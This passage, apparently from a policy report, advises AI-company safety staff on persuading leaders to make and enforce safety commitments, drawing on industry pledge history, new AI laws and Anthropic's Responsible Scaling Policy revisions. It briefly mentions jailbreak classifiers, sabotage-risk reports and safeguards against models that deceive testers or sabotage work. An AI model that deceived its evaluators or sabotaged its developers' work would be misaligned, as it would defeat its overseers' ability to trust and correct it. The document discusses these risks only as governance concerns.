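The paper estimates a relative decrease in emissions of 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants. These appear to be yearly averages, because the same calculation has a typical utility's emissions falling about 70%, from 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000. Few real utilities could have changed that much in four years, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. The model also compares levels of emissions, so part of the gap may have existed before the program began.

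The early joiners had helped negotiate the rules and were under more pressure: their states' members of Congress voted for environmental measures more often, they spent more on dealing with regulators, and they were better known. They had also invested more in pollution controls before the program began. Late joiners had invested less than even the companies that stayed out, but by joining they could share in the early joiners' reputation. Staying out could also be embarrassing. A nonprofit put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

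If an AI company signs a finished pledge after its rivals, an advocate inside it should therefore try to get a budget or a specific test approved at the same time. Otherwise the company may do nothing beyond signing. Persuading a reluctant company to sign sooner might not help much, because the utilities that signed early seem to have acted on pressures that existed before they signed.

The analogy is weaker in one respect. The program produced 124 agreements, so few people were likely to notice a utility that did nothing, especially one that joined after October 1996. That month, the government announced that participants had already promised almost half of the cuts the United States had pledged internationally. Fewer companies have signed the AI pledges, and most are famous, so people are more likely to notice if one does nothing.

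### The effect of being watched

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked at when companies keep a promise to police themselves. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment.

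Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a company's existing willingness to comply but can't replace enforcement that deters.

In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky summarizes the finding as one about regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists" and quotes Short's suggestion that activists can provide "another source of surveillance". An AI safety team may gain more from a regulator who asks questions every month than from a large fine that no one expects to pay. The team also benefits when the regulator questions its rivals.

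Clean-air inspectors had decades of practice and legal limits to check against. The public bodies that oversee AI developers are new and depend heavily on information the companies send them. The facilities also promised to obey existing rules, whereas many AI pledges cover conduct that no law yet addresses.

### Legal duties inside AI companies

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show they comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Act applies either way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

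In that chapter, signers commit to defining "clear responsibilities" for systemic risk at every level of the organization, giving the people responsible "appropriate resources", and promoting a "healthy risk culture". The head of a safety team gains most from the promise of resources, which covers staff, money, information and computing power. If the team can't get enough computing time for its tests, its head can tell the finance department that the shortage is a compliance problem.

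Individual researchers gain more from the code's part on risk culture. It lists signs of a healthy culture, including room to challenge decisions about risk, enough independence for the staff who assess risk, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it would still have to decide what counts as "appropriate".

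California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more useful to someone who wants to hold the company to what it has published. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

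California law requires the company to "comply with" its own framework, which makes following that text a legal duty. A researcher who gets a particular test into the framework can later tell a product manager that skipping it may break the law. The duty also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework short and general. The company can change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

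The law gives security and incident-response staff deadlines that their managers can't extend. The company must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Large developers must give staff a protected, anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, update the person who made the report every month, and take the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. This means a department head can't stop a junior evaluator's report from reaching the board. However, these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who notices a problem may have to rely on other laws.

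Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53's rules on frameworks and incidents, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The embarrassment and legal trouble of a public case therefore give companies more reason to comply than the fine does.

The first prominent allegation of a breach was about the wording of a company's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, *Fortune* reported. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging work. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that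 could also act autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

This was an outside group's accusation, not a state finding. OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53, so a similar dispute would now be based on a different document.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks from January 1, 2027, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The staff who investigate incidents gain the most, because the company can't meet a three-day deadline unless they already have access to logs and can reach someone with authority. The short deadline could also hurt an investigation if lawyers take over before the engineers have worked out what happened.

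Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require them. The staff who run evaluations and keep compliance records stand to gain, because the company has to produce their files as evidence. An auditor can also ask why the company overruled a recommendation, which an employee may find risky to do. How much staff gain will depend on whether the auditors look at launch decisions or mainly at documents.

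### The standards body that three developers plan

OpenAI disclosed on September 15, 2026, that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

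The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Li Jia (李佳) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

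As planned in September, the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. It would also work out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments, which could matter a great deal to safety staff. At present, if a safety researcher and a product manager disagree about what a pledge requires, their own executives decide. With a published standard, the researcher could cite an answer that neither of them wrote.

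The working group had not settled whether the body should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing. It also had not decided who would have to take part. The first round of assessments was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, and some people in the industry feared that the standards would shut out competitors.

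The three companies modeled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. But FINRA has powers that the September plan did not give the AI body. Federal law generally obliges brokers who deal with the public to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. No one had set out what the AI body could do to a developer that ignored it.

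Without such powers, the new body would look more like Responsible Care. Antitrust law makes the problem harder because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement, as King and Lenox noted about the chemical industry.

In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, argued that outside testers can find flaws but can't change a company's behavior on their own. That would also take measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix the problems and a clear division of responsibility. Without these, Bogen warned, an evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise".

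### Whether pledges lead to laws or delay them

Supporters of voluntary pledges often present them as a step toward regulation. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford gives the example of aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations and government rules later built on them. Once several companies have shown that a practice works, legislators can copy it with more confidence and are less likely to write a rule that does more harm than good.

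Pledges can affect a company's legal liability even without a new statute. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test for a danger before release, one that skips the test will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. A safety advocate can therefore take a widely adopted pledge to the company's lawyers, who may worry about a lawsuit even if they expect no one to enforce the pledge.

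The history of AI frameworks partly supports this view. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs voluntarily in 2023, and by 2026 California's SB 53 required large developers to have one. But the law lets each company define its own thresholds for catastrophic risk, as the Seoul commitments did. The pledges may have both made the law easier to pass and determined how much it required.

The opposing argument is that companies make pledges to avoid legislation. The utilities behind Climate Challenge said openly that they wanted to avoid mandates. The Department of Energy encouraged them, saying that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". German industry made a similar bargain in 1995, when it promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% and the government signaled that it would not introduce an energy tax. If a program like Climate Challenge produces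 no measurable improvement overall, the public has gone years without a law it might otherwise have had.

Neither example proves that a law would have passed without the pledge. It is also unclear whether the planned AI standards body, which the companies turned to after the federal plan stalled, would make it easier to create a federal regulator or give Congress a reason not to.

Wildeford also doubts that AI leaves enough time to turn good practice into rules gradually. Aviation had decades to do this, but AI systems can go from guessing at random to outperforming people on a task in two or three years. A developer that keeps a burdensome promise may also lose ground to one that doesn't. Industries often get safety laws only after a disaster; Pennsylvania, for example, passed its dam safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911. Wildeford worries that an AI disaster could be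 too large to learn from.

An advocate can't settle this argument but can find out which side their company is on by asking its lobbyists whether it supports making the pledge compulsory. A company that intends to keep a costly promise has a commercial reason to want its rivals bound by it too. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. If a company signs a pledge and then lobbies against a bill with the same content, its safety staff should expect it to break the pledge when keeping it becomes expensive.

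## Persuading company leaders to commit

An executive who signs an external commitment gives up some freedom to decide differently later. In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson report that, according to one employee, some executives hold back from responsible-AI work because they don't want to set a precedent that people will later hold them to. A safety advocate wants the commitment because people can hold the executive to it, and this makes it harder to ask for than a bigger budget.

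Since the early 1990s, management researchers have used the term "issue selling" for employees' efforts to draw top managers' attention to a problem and shape how those managers understand it. These researchers assume that no issue is important to a company until someone argues that it is.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* describes a 2001 study in which 42 midlevel managers at a nonprofit hospital recounted their attempts to raise issues with their leaders. They had to choose how to present an issue, whom to involve and when to raise it, all of which depended on knowing the organization well. The evidence comes from one hospital and reflects what the managers believed had worked. They also mostly needed their leaders' attention, while an advocate who wants a public promise must then persuade leaders to sign it.

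### Picking the moment

Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997), in *Reading the wind*, asked middle managers what made it a good time to raise an issue. The managers most often named top managers who were willing to listen and a supportive culture. An advocate can't create either in a week, but news events can change overnight what leaders will listen to.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, mostly in the United States, whose work involved responsible AI. Most commonly, the organizations acted only when journalists or regulators pushed them. Some employees anticipated that pressure in meetings by asking "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" (an investigative newsroom). In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in models about to ship.

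Those interviews took place in late 2019. Wang and colleagues spoke to 16 practitioners at 13 companies between July and September 2023, and all of them mentioned fear of bad press. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one called this "the most effective thing". Some found cases in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI.

Another company's failure can persuade leaders better than a forecast because it has already happened, to people who probably thought they had the risk under control, and citing it doesn't accuse anyone in the room. OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in gave safety staff at every other developer such an example. They could ask whether their own company would have noticed a similar break-in, and propose a public promise about test security while leaders were still worried.

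However, fear of the press can discourage leaders from making public promises. One participant's company was working on responsible AI but wouldn't talk about it or do anything visible, because that would give critics something to attack. A scandal may therefore persuade leaders to pay for more testing but make them less willing to promise it publicly.

Good press motivated companies much less, with one notable exception. A participant's organization received a public ethics award and then felt it had to live up to it, somewhat as if someone else had made a commitment on the company's behalf.

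Several participants had more resources for responsible AI when business was good and lost them during hiring freezes, so it is easier to persuade leaders to make a promise that requires new staff when the economy is strong. But during an AI boom, companies also have more to lose from delay. Most participants thought generative AI had made people more aware of the technology's harms, and one added that it had "mostly pushed the innovation impulse".

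An advocate who misses one opportunity may handle the next one better. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* followed staff at a high-tech manufacturer over six years as they tried to bring environmental concerns into the design of new manufacturing processes. Their tactics changed significantly, partly because they learned from earlier attempts and partly because the group had built up assets it could use. A small early request can therefore be worth making even if it wins little by itself.

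### Finding allies

After their interviews, Rakova and colleagues ran a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed how to change a fictional AI company. Several groups thought that insiders and outsiders needed each other, because insiders can see more of what the company is doing and outsiders can push harder without risking repercussions at work. The participants were already interested in responsible AI, so this is informed opinion and not a test of what works.

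Campaigns for gay rights at work provide better-documented examples. *How Activists Collaboratively Divide the Labor of Making Change* (Buchter and Lobbedez, 2025) describes organizations that pursued a shared agenda by taking different roles. Each group's role depended on whether it worked inside or outside companies, what it knew, and whether it preferred to persuade or disrupt.

The same division of labor could help at an AI company. If a watchdog accuses the company of having no plan for a model that deceives its testers, an employee who arrives the next day with a plan will look helpful. The employee and the watchdog don't have to coordinate. An employee who passes confidential information to the watchdog takes a much bigger risk than one who only proposes a plan.

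Employees at other companies can also be allies. *Inhabited ecosystems* examines mid-1990s campaigns for domestic partner benefits, which extend workplace benefits to employees' unmarried partners, at 24 organizations in Minneapolis–St. Paul. It traces how employee activists advanced change through relationships across organizations. Such contacts are useful to AI staff proposing a joint pledge, because their executives are likely to ask first whether rivals will sign. Confidentiality agreements limit how much employees at different companies can tell one another.

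Leaders sometimes accept advice from a consultant that they have ignored from their own staff. A finance worker in Wang and colleagues' study had heard that it was much easier to push things through as an outside adviser. Another participant said that consultants base their recommendations on what they expect to matter in future, and that these predictions can be self-fulfilling.

Inside the company, the advocate has to work out who can approve a commitment. Engineers and ethics staff often see product managers as the people who decide. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States. The managers instead thought their job was to uphold standards that executives had set, and some assumed that another team had already checked whether a product was responsible.

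A product manager who agrees with the advocate therefore probably can't commit the company to anything. Product managers can still be useful supporters, because the lack of a rule affects their work. One interviewee said that when leaders make their expectations clear, everyone else feels free to say what worries them. Another said that promotions depend on shipping products, so stopping a launch without telling people how to proceed is a disaster.

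Executives can become interested in responsible AI by chance, as one participant's chief executive did after attending an academic conference on fairness and accountability. Another participant noted that executives also worry about their personal reputations. Rakova and colleagues cite research on corporate privacy by Bamberger and Mulligan, who recommended putting privacy on the board's agenda to secure attention and money. The board is also a sensible place to propose an external commitment, since its members may have to answer for it if the company breaks it.

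### Matching the argument to the listener

Deng and colleagues found four approaches that practitioners thought could win more support from their teams or leaders: making the work easier to do, appealing to long-term profit and reputation, pointing to customer demand, and citing existing and future regulation.

The best argument depends on who is listening. One participant in Wang and colleagues' study adapted a standard set of arguments to each listener, because a data scientist and someone who manages model risk want different things. Another had colleagues who cared deeply about AI safety and would take fairness seriously when it was presented as part of AI's long-term benefit to people, but not as a matter of compliance.

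Three participants recommended combining a number with a story about a user's experience. The story was usually easier to find than the number. Advocates at leading AI developers also have trouble finding numbers, because no one can say with much confidence how much a given test lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

Leaders' existing promises can help staff win new ones. One participant had the most success by linking responsible AI to executives' existing environmental commitments. Another would cite a letter in which the chief executive praised rigor and quality, and present a proposal as a way to achieve them.

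### Bringing a draft

Leaders may agree with an advocate in principle and still do nothing because no one has worked out what the company should do. In *Escaping the Ellipsis of Diversity*, Buchter (2020) used interviews and archived web pages to study how gay-rights activists in France dealt with this problem from the mid-2000s. Many companies' diversity policies promised action on "gender, disability, age . . .", and activists complained that companies did nothing for the minorities covered only by the ellipsis.

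The activists wrote free materials and model programs that a company could use immediately. Employers used them to flesh out their diversity commitments, which gave the activists more influence over what those commitments meant. The activists also used the materials to expose companies whose commitments were superficial, because an employer with access to a free, ready-made program could hardly claim that it didn't know how to include gay employees.

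These companies had already made a vague promise, so the case is better evidence about how to make a commitment specific than about how to persuade leaders to make one. AI companies have often made vague promises too. A safety team at a company that promised "sufficient resources" at Seoul could bring its leaders a page stating how many evaluators and how much computing time that means for the next model.

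Nine of the 16 people Wang and colleagues interviewed said companies were far more likely to adopt measures that took little effort. One promoted an internal review by stressing how quick it was. Another added a fairness improvement to a hardware change that was happening anyway. A third persuaded teams to delay deployment for a set number of weeks, agreed in advance, while they showed they were working on the problem. Teams accepted the delay because they knew when it would end, though they may still release the product with the problem unsolved.

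An advocate who keeps removing whatever leaders dislike from a proposal may end up with a promise to do what the company already does. One participant described the job as being a "steering wheel" rather than a gate, and admitted that this rules out radical change. Before removing the last difficult clause, the advocate can check whether the draft would have changed any of the company's decisions in the past year. If not, the advocate may do better to wait for another opportunity, because leaders who have just signed something will be reluctant to reopen the subject.

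### Laws that have not arrived yet

Deng and colleagues describe compliance with existing and expected regulation as a powerful way to secure investment in responsible AI. Staff can present the work as a condition of doing business, which makes sense even to colleagues who don't share their ethical concerns. The argument works particularly well at companies with established legal and compliance departments, because leaders there are used to spending money to reduce legal risk.

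Even before a law takes effect, it can influence a company. Someone at a large financial company told Wang and colleagues that it already followed stricter rules than the law required, in case the law changed. Another participant's reason for going beyond the law was that companies that don't act voluntarily are likely to face stricter requirements.

The two reasons lead to different commitments. A company preparing for a law has reason to build something that will satisfy a future inspector, while one hoping to prevent a law needs to do only enough to impress legislators and may lose interest once the bill fails.

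Expected regulation can also discourage commitments. One participant saw a reason not to exceed current requirements, because a future law might conflict with what the company had built. Another worried that responsible-AI work might create legal risk, and that even a weak lawsuit could expose embarrassing documents. Company lawyers might oppose a new safety test on the same grounds, since a test that finds a danger also creates a record that the company knew about it.

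Legal pressure does not guarantee good work either. In the studies of finance, hiring and health care that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies often formally required fairness testing to signal their commitment but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

The review covers research published up to August 2025, before the first American state laws on frontier AI took effect. Advocates can now point to legal deadlines as well as the possibility of regulation. A safety team could cite the Illinois audits due in 2028 and propose a public commitment to an audit in 2027, arguing that the company will need an auditor anyway and would benefit from the practice. This won't persuade leaders who expect the requirement to be dropped before it takes effect.

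### A survey of principles, policies and leadership

A survey by Smith and colleagues is relevant to whether the work changes once leaders commit. To supplement their interviews, they surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs, recruited through an online survey site. About half were product managers, and slightly more than half lived in the United States. The survey asked which of eight responsible-AI practices they had adopted and about conditions at their workplace.

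| Condition at the workplace | Smallest odds ratio | Largest odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership commitment | 1.94 | 4.42 |
| Responsible-AI principles | 1.83 (protecting data privacy) | 7.06 (taking training) |
| A policy on generative AI | 2.20 (auditing tools) | 14.44 (adversarial testing) |

All three conditions were associated with higher adoption of every practice, after controlling for company size and industry. Clear incentives were associated with higher adoption of six of the eight practices. The exceptions were protecting data privacy and documenting data or models, which people can often do without anyone's permission.

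Smith and colleagues say that favorable conditions made some practices up to fourteen times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). If 5% of people at companies without a policy carried out adversarial testing (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 14.44 would imply about 43% at companies with one, roughly nine times the share. The estimate is also imprecise, because only 14.2% of the sample, or about 43 people, reported any adversarial testing.

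A survey that questions people once can't show that policies cause testing. A company may write policies and run tests because its leaders were already cautious. People who care about responsible AI may also be more likely to know that a policy exists. Sometimes the practice comes before the policy. In their interviews, Smith and colleagues found organizations that had turned employees' informal habits into official procedures. The survey also relied entirely on self-reports.

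A company can have principles, a policy and committed leaders without promising anything to outsiders, so the results also don't show whether a public commitment would add anything. At most, they suggest that a safety advocate who wins a set of principles should keep asking for a policy and for leaders who visibly back it. Google funded the research, though the findings aren't flattering to the technology industry.

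### Selling safety as good business

Many advocates argue that responsible AI is good for business. According to Deng and colleagues, appeals to customer trust, the company's brand and lower legal risk are among practitioners' main strategies for persuading leaders. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed argued that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterward.

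Staff have good reasons to make this argument. Ten of Wang and colleagues' participants said that responsible AI came second to a product's usefulness and financial success, and one doubted that any company would care much "until it starts hurting their wallets". The argument is also true for some companies. One participant worked for a small hiring-technology company that would make no money without the trust of its customers, who couldn't risk using biased systems.

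Critics object that this turns ethics into branding. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, or followed ethical practices only when these suited the business. Practitioners in many studies agreed that appeals to profit tended to produce superficial compliance. A participant in Wang and colleagues' study saw the same problem in the competition to look responsible about more advanced AI, where a company doesn't have to do much because no one agrees on how much is enough.

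The objection is strongest where customers can't judge the quality of the work, as with most tests for dangerous capabilities. It is weaker when a customer asks for something specific. Deng and colleagues mention two studies in which work on explaining models' outputs gained support once staff could show that customers wanted it. If a bank won't sign a contract without seeing test results, the safety team has a business case for the tests, because a press release won't be enough to get the contract signed.

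Profit also gives a company too little reason to prevent harms that fall mainly on other people. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the developer would bear only part of the harm, perhaps a small part. An advocate who has argued for months that safety is profitable will be in a weak position when it isn't profitable for a particular launch, because the finance director can accept that argument and still conclude that the company should skip a safety test.

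Leaders also respond to things besides money. One of Wang and colleagues' participants found that appeals to colleagues' morals often worked, and two thought that even acting responsibly for show could make more responsibility possible. Wang and colleagues add that for this to happen, outsiders must not reward empty statements or punish companies too harshly for honest efforts that fail.

On balance, the business case is a good way to get leaders to consider a commitment, but it shouldn't determine what the commitment contains. The commitment doesn't have to state the reasons that persuaded the company to sign. For example, an executive may agree to a test because a large customer wants it. If the commitment says only that the company will run the test before every launch, it will still apply after that customer leaves.

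## Wording a commitment so that staff can enforce it

An employee who thinks the company is about to break a commitment needs it to be worded so that a skeptical colleague will read it the same way. If it says only "we take security seriously," a manager can agree with it and still refuse to change anything.

A commitment is easiest to enforce when it specifies what triggers the duty, what the company must then do, who is responsible, when the work is due, what the company must publish, and how it can make exceptions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best example to study because it was the first safety framework and the company has revised it eight times. The table uses version 3.4 (July 2026).

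| Part | Example from the policy | What an employee can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Ask for the evidence that a model is above or below the line |
| Required action | Keep protections at least as strong as the current ones | Object to a change that weakens them |
| Named owner | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Take the question to one person who has to answer it |
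| Deadline | A report on risks every three to six months | Show that the company is late |
| Duty to publish | A public version of each report that discloses every redaction | Compare the public version with the internal one |
| Rule for exceptions | The board approves any change, and Anthropic publishes it by the day it takes effect | Tell an authorized change from a breach |

If a commitment lacks a deadline, an owner or a rule for exceptions, someone who wants to launch can easily answer objections based on it. Staff can't show that the company is late if there is no deadline, and each department can assume that another is handling the work if no owner is named. Leaders will make exceptions even without a rule for them, but then nobody has to record or defend those exceptions.

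A commitment can contain all six parts and still leave the company a lot of discretion. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also doesn't have to give advance notice of changes, so it could publish a weaker policy the same day it takes effect. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite, denies that the company can revise the policy whenever it likes. He points out that he started pushing for the rewrite in February 2025 and it took a year. That is good evidence that a complete rewrite is slow, but smaller changes are evidently quicker, since Anthropic made four more amendments in the next five months.

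### Precise rules and a three-day delay

Anthropic's 2023 policy consisted mainly of conditional promises. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards for increasingly capable models, and committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put the next set in place in time. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in significant detail but had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more. Staff therefore had very little text to enforce for the worst risks, though they had firm text for the nearer ones.

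In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways it had fallen short. It had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It had replaced some of the tests named in the policy without amending the text. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and those in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case.

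If the promise had been to test models "regularly", nobody could have found a three-day lapse. But version 2.0, released with the review, extended the testing interval from three months to six and replaced several fixed numbers with general requirements. Anthropic's reason was that the shorter cycle had pushed teams to test often instead of improving their methods. That is plausible, but one of the first clauses Anthropic relaxed was the one whose breach was easiest to prove. An advocate can make a number harder to relax by writing its purpose next to it, so that anyone who wants to change it has to explain how else the company will achieve that purpose.

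| Version | Date | Changes that matter to staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Ties levels of ability to safeguards, with a promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows six months between evaluations and gives teams more choice of method |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
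| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause; adds a Roadmap and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the research threshold again; lets the company limit fully unredacted Risk Reports to a group of at least 200 employees |

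The escape clause also broadened, from a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency" in 2023 to a wider one in the second version, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. Under the wider clause, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. An advocate who had quoted only the promise to pause would have missed this exception, which was in a footnote.

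Anthropic handles its duties under laws such as California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. The policy remains voluntary, so its effect depends on how people inside the company treat it.

### What the policy did inside the company

Karnofsky published a long account of this when version 3.0 came out. He is not a neutral witness, since he began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after its adoption, joined full time in January 2025, and was defending a revision he had led. But his account includes failures as well as successes, and few outsiders could have seen either.

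Karnofsky's best example of success is defense against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The ASL-3 standard called for strong defenses against jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic responded by developing classifiers, programs that screen what users send and what the model returns. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy.

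He puts more weight on what happened in other departments. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap and reliable. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and worked with partners that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms. Many of these people were busy and had different ideas about what was dangerous.

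Everyone knew that Anthropic had publicly declared the goal and that its leaders supported it, so anyone who put the goal at risk could expect objections and perhaps a complaint to someone senior. The Responsible Scaling Officer also met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very much like the policy, but he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

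This is unusually direct evidence that a published goal can help departments coordinate. But it comes from one company and from a person whose job was to make the policy work, and no one can observe how Anthropic would have operated without the policy.

Karnofsky welcomes the extra security hiring that the policy prompted, but says the policy also concentrated effort on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems. He worries that less glamorous improvements, which would have protected against many kinds of attack, got too little attention as a result.

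Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it required defending against even technically skilled employees who were authorized to use the weights, which Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a lower standard, which the company could probably have met without the new data limits. A required action is hard to enforce if two competent engineers can't agree on whether it is finished. A better clause would have specified which attackers the defenses had to stop and how to test whether they worked.

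The higher thresholds caused the most trouble. People at Anthropic generally understood them to require protection against government-backed attacks, and the company's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something about as disruptive. According to him, the urgency that had driven the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could either attempt projects that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't take effect soon.

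The distant thresholds still led to some early work. Anthropic released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on the danger of its models acting against the company's intentions, "as practice" for duties it might later have under the policy.

Karnofsky also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, because the company could be obliged to stop if it found that a model had crossed one of these lines. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable judgment, but the problem resembles the earlier invented example of a company that avoids a test because it might reveal an expensive flaw. A severe consequence gives staff more leverage once a trigger has been met, but it also gives everyone else a reason to deny that the trigger has been met. The people who judge whether a model has crossed a line therefore need some independence from those who would lose out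 if it had.

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it published a report explaining why it thought they were good enough. Karnofsky has since seen many decisions about exemptions or changes to the classifiers in which someone pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This discouraged changes that would increase risk. An employee needs no formal power to raise the point, and a manager who thinks the change is justified can still make it.

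Having to write such reports can also expose embarrassing facts. Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed a classifier gap that the company had failed to notice for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### What the Roadmap and Risk Reports replaced

Karnofsky thinks the old list of thresholds and safeguards was meant to serve three purposes at once: to describe what would make AI safe worldwide, to give the company a structure for assessing risk in public, and to push staff to build safeguards quickly. Version 3.0 addressed each purpose in a separate text.

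The most demanding standards, such as protecting model weights from governments, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to promote them but says it can't commit to following them if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace.

Anthropic now makes its public assessment in Risk Reports, which cover released models and some that only employees use. In them, the company must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. It must also either follow the practices a report describes or track and report noteworthy deviations, which makes the habit Karnofsky noticed a requirement.

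Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals, most with target dates. It is meant to force progress, although Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Karnofsky expects missed goals to embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in performance reviews. He concedes that this is a weaker threat than having to stop training new models.

Staff lost the implied promise to pause when safeguards were not ready, and critics dispute whether removing it broke the company's word. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In one, it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. An employee would struggle to prove either, because both depend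 on what rivals are doing in private.

Anthropic can also choose to pause at any time. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). So a company can act cautiously without a binding promise. But without one, staff who want a pause have to persuade leaders that it is wise, because they can't argue that the company already promised to pause.

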